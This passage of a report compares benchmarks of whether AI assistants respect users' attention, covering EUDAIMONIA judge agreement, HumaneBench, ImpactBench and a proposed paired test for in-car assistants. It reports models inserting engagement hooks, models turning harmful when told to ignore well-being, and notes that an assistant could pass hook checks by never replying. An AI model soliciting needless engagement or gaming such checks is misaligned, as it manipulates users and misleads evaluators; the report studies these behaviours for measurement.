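Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. GPT-5.4, given the same replies and instructions, found them in 79.3%. To see which judge was closer to human opinion, the researchers had pairs of people label 20 replies. The two people agreed on 95% of them. Claude matched the human labels 82.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5% and GPT-5.4 57.5%. Claude's 49.3% figure is therefore more believable, though 20 replies is a small sample.

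When the researchers paraphrased messages without changing their meaning, Claude's verdict on hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any requirement. The exact rate is uncertain because those comparisons came from only two original messages. Still, a developer shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points in hook scores, or compare scores from different judges.

### Better scores, mostly for newer models

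Overall scores are more dependable because all three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The table covers eight of the 26 models and shows the share of checks each one failed, according to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | First reply | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
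| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% | not tested |

In the first results, published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 27.2%. In September, Grok 4.7 scored half that. Its maker, xAI, had gone from the worst score to the best in 19 months. Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate on hooks in particular, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model.

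By September the test messages had been public for four months, so companies could have trained their models on them. But the researchers had kept the longer conversations private, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored best on those too, so the improvement is probably real, at least for casual chat.

More capable models aren't necessarily better at respecting users' attention. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability but failed more of these checks. A carmaker that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new one will be better at letting people end a conversation.

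### Longer conversations and longer thinking

The private set contains 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply met every requirement but a later one did not. Each model wrote a reply at every turn, with ChatGPT's original replies to the earlier turns left in place. Of the 15 models tested on both this set and first replies, 13 failed a larger share of checks on this set.

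Part of this rise comes from how failures were counted. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the requirement, so longer conversations gave it more chances to fail. A model with a 13.8% chance of breaking a requirement in each reply would fail 26% of checks over two replies, if the replies were independent. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1%, so its higher rate isn't evidence that its replies got worse as the conversation went on.

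In a smaller experiment, the researchers continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with an AI model playing the user. Among checks that a model had passed in its first reply, the failure rate rose from 25.6% in the second reply to 31.5% in the fourth. The models were older and the user was simulated, but the rise suggests that testing only single replies can miss habits that develop later. For example, an assistant in a car might answer the first request in one line but chat freely by the fifth.

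Extra thinking made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model tested with different amounts of it. The model failed 30.8% of checks when it answered immediately and 30.9% when it could use up to 10,000 tokens to reason first. Its hook rate fell slightly, from 36.3% to 34.1%. This may be because a model that doesn't treat a friendly invitation to return as a fault has nothing to work out. Thinking might help more with recognising a busy user, which requires inference from evidence, but it would also make the user wait longer.

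### HumaneBench and the value of attention

HumaneBench, released in late 2025, addresses attention more directly. Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, created it based on eight principles. One is that technology should respect users' attention as "a finite, precious resource", as worded in the news report *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*.

The test has 800 scenarios, and Built In lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 among the 15 models tested. ForkLog's examples of the scenarios include a teenager who asks whether to skip meals to lose weight, someone short of money who asks about a payday loan, and a student who plans to stay up all night before an exam. The student is closest to a busy user, since each extra paragraph delays revision or sleep, but a long answer wouldn't put anyone in danger.

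The benchmark tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to put humane principles first, and with instructions to disregard people's well-being. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that many models scored higher when told to prioritise the principles, and that most became harmful when told to ignore well-being. BambooHR reports that nearly all models failed to respect users' attention even with no special instructions.

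Because assistants are sensitive to instructions, a carmaker could make one more considerate with a few sentences in its system prompt, and a company that wanted more usage could undo that just as easily.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest because companies have replaced many of those models. In an early 2026 release of ImpactBench, MIT Media Lab applied HumaneBench's criteria to 14 models. They averaged 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest average the lab reported for any set of criteria, but that figure reflects more than attention. The September results from *EUDAIMONIA* suggest that some newer models are less likely to prolong conversations, although the two benchmarks have different rules.

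HumaneBench also scores a single reply to each invented scenario. Erika Anderson, who was then leading the work, defended this choice in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*. She accepted that people have whole conversations with chatbots, but thought single replies could still reveal patterns across models.

### ImpactBench and the persistent user

ImpactBench tests whole conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned 26 existing and new benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 criteria. Some concern good behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and others concern harm, such as encouraging excessive use.

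For each criterion, an AI model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for six turns, with a personality, a reason for asking and a hidden aim of making the assistant fail. It had to pressure the assistant at set points, for instance by revealing a deadline or disputing the last answer. An AI judge then read the whole conversation.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports results for ten models across 48,540 conversations. The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time.

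The 1.7% success rate probably comes from a single criterion, with one success in 60 conversations (six scenarios for each of ten models). The simulated user was also trying to make the model fail. Experts who read a sample of conversations from across the benchmark thought that 71% of them put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Someone who keeps pressing a chatbot for company has, in a sense, asked it to continue. The result shows that nearly any model will invite more conversation under that pressure, but MIT Media Lab warns against reading such scores as rates in ordinary use.

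The AI judge matched the majority of an outside panel of experts in 83.3% of cases. That is reasonably good, but the experts often disagreed, and on some criteria their agreement was barely above chance.

Overall averages depend heavily on the choice of criteria and models. In the early 2026 release, every model did better at avoiding harm than at doing good, while the ten models in the October release, as a group, did the opposite. A company that wants to know whether its assistant lets people leave should check the score for that criterion and read the conversations, which the site publishes.

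### What the three leave out

*EUDAIMONIA* is unlikely to include busy users because of how the researchers built it. To filter for casual conversation, they told an AI judge to discard messages that seek information, such as "What is the capital of France?" The judge would likewise have discarded a driver's request for a restaurant. Even if the request had passed the filter, the model would have had no information about the merge, because the test sends only the text of the opening message, with no system prompt.

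HumaneBench's example scenarios are dilemmas that people bring to a chatbot when they have time to type. ImpactBench's simulated users have circumstances and deadlines, but nobody in its published examples is driving or at a hospital bedside.

The other gap is that an assistant could pass every hook check by never replying, because an empty reply contains no hook. ImpactBench partly guards against this with its criteria for good behaviour. The tests of hints and alerts in the previous section penalise missed messages, but they mostly ignore how busy the person is.

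### Asking the same thing twice

A test of restraint could use pairs of requests like those suggested for training in the previous section, identical except that one includes a sign that the user is busy. If the replies differ consistently over several runs, the sign caused the difference.

For a car, the sign could be the "wait" signal described earlier, or the sound of the indicator and a driver who breaks off mid-sentence. For a nurse, it could be the barcode scan. The version without the sign should contain something of similar length, such as a signal that the car is parked, because any change to the prompt may shorten the model's answer. Some pairs should contain a decoy, such as a user who mentions driving to work that morning. That user isn't driving now and should get a full answer.

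The requests should include some that can wait, some that help with the task and a few emergencies. The tester would then score four things:

- **Length.** How many seconds does the reply take to say?
- **Hooks.** Does it end with a question, or contain any of the eight patterns?
- **Critical information.** Does it include the facts the user needs now? People who know the work, such as driving instructors or nurses, would list these in advance.
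- **Return to normal.** Once the sign has gone, does the assistant deliver what it held, and answer the next request as fully as before?

The scores are most useful side by side. The table gives invented results for four assistants, each given the restaurant request three times. The last column shows whether the assistant answers a driver who asks during the merge which lane to take.

| Assistant | Words when parked | Words when merging | Words after the merge | Names the lane |
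|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the driver | 60 | 4 | 58 | Yes |
| Always brief | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Slow to recover | 60 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Holds back everything | 60 | 4 | 58 | No |

Ranked by average length alone, the assistant that adapts would come third, at about 41 words. The assistant that is always brief would come second, at 20 words, although it says five times as much as the adaptive one during the merge. The assistant that holds back everything would come first, but it would leave the driver in the wrong lane.

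Length and closing questions can be checked without an AI judge. A judge would still be needed to detect the other hooks, and it should be given the user's situation so that it doesn't label a deferred answer as a cliffhanger. Using the same judge for both halves of a pair would reduce the effect of differences in strictness between judges, because the score that matters is the difference between the halves. Each request should appear in several wordings, because paraphrasing often changed the verdict on hooks.

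The tester should run the whole test on the finished product, because a car assistant may have a system prompt, a gate and a synthetic voice, each of which can change what the driver hears. Part of the test should stay private, as the longer conversations did.

### Putting a price on silence

A proactive assistant also needs a score for its choice of moments. Suppose a test contains 100 moments, and 10 of them need speech, for example because the driver is about to take the wrong lane. A miss costs 20 points and a needless remark costs 1:

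cost = 20 × misses + needless remarks

| Behaviour | Misses | Needless remarks | Correct choices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always speaks | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| Never speaks | 10 | 0 | 90% | 200 |
| Chooses its moments | 1 | 9 | 90% | 29 |

The last two assistants make the right choice equally often, so a benchmark that reported only the share of correct choices would give them the same score, even though staying silent does about seven times as much harm.

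Whether always speaking scores better than never speaking depends on how common the important moments are. If only 2 of the 100 moments needed speech, always speaking would get a penalty of 98 and never speaking a penalty of 40. The test should therefore include important moments as often as they occur in real use, or the tester should adjust the result to match.

With these penalties, the assistant should speak whenever its message has more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being needed. That threshold suits a quiet road. During a merge, the penalty for a needless remark might be 5 points, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 5. A benchmark that used the same penalties at every moment would reward an assistant for being equally talkative everywhere.

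The formula also gives the same score to a two-word warning and a one-minute speech. A small penalty for each word would fix that. At 0.02 points a word, the penalty for the assistant that chooses its moments would be 1.8 points if its 18 remarks averaged 5 words, and 21.6 points if they averaged 60. The penalty per word has to stay small compared with the penalty for a miss, or the assistant could improve its score by leaving out information the driver needs.

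Ten important moments are too few for a real test, because an assistant that handled all ten correctly could still have a true miss rate of about 26%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 important moments with no misses. Important moments are rare on ordinary drives, so the tester would have to collect or stage extra ones and give each less weight when calculating the total penalty.

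### Checking the scores against drivers

The penalties in the example are invented. A study of drivers could supply real ones, but a test of models alone can't. Suppose that in a simulator, drivers brake late in 1 of every 10 cases when the assistant misses a warning, and that a needless remark leads to late braking in 1 extra case out of every 200. A miss would then carry 20 times the penalty of a needless remark. If needless remarks during merges led to late braking in 1 of every 40 cases, their penalty would be 5, compared with 1 for other needless remarks.

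Only a study with people can show whether a shorter reply helps. Suppose an assistant tells a driver "After the merge," which takes about a second to say. A driver who trusts the reply will look at the road, but one who wonders whether the assistant understood may look at the screen. A benchmark that scores only the reply would give the model the same score in both cases.

These benchmarks don't measure actual effects on people, as their makers acknowledge. *EUDAIMONIA* measures behaviour that may lead to harm rather than harm itself. MIT Media Lab calls linking its scores to real outcomes an essential next step, and Erika Anderson wrote that "benchmarks don't show actual human impact".

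A joint study could use a driving simulator to compare about six assistants with very different scores on the paired test. Drivers would merge, make requests to the assistant and perform a detection response task (DRT), while the researchers recorded late braking, glances at the screen and whether each driver got the information they needed.

If the assistants that scored best on the benchmark also left drivers most alert, developers could use the benchmark alone for routine updates and repeat the driver study after larger changes, such as a new voice. Testing six assistants would give only a rough check, so developers should still watch for problems on the road. If the scores didn't match the driving results, developers should trust the driving results and change the benchmark. For example, if drivers kept glancing at the screen after four-word replies but not after eight-word ones, developers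 should stop giving the four-word replies a better score for length.
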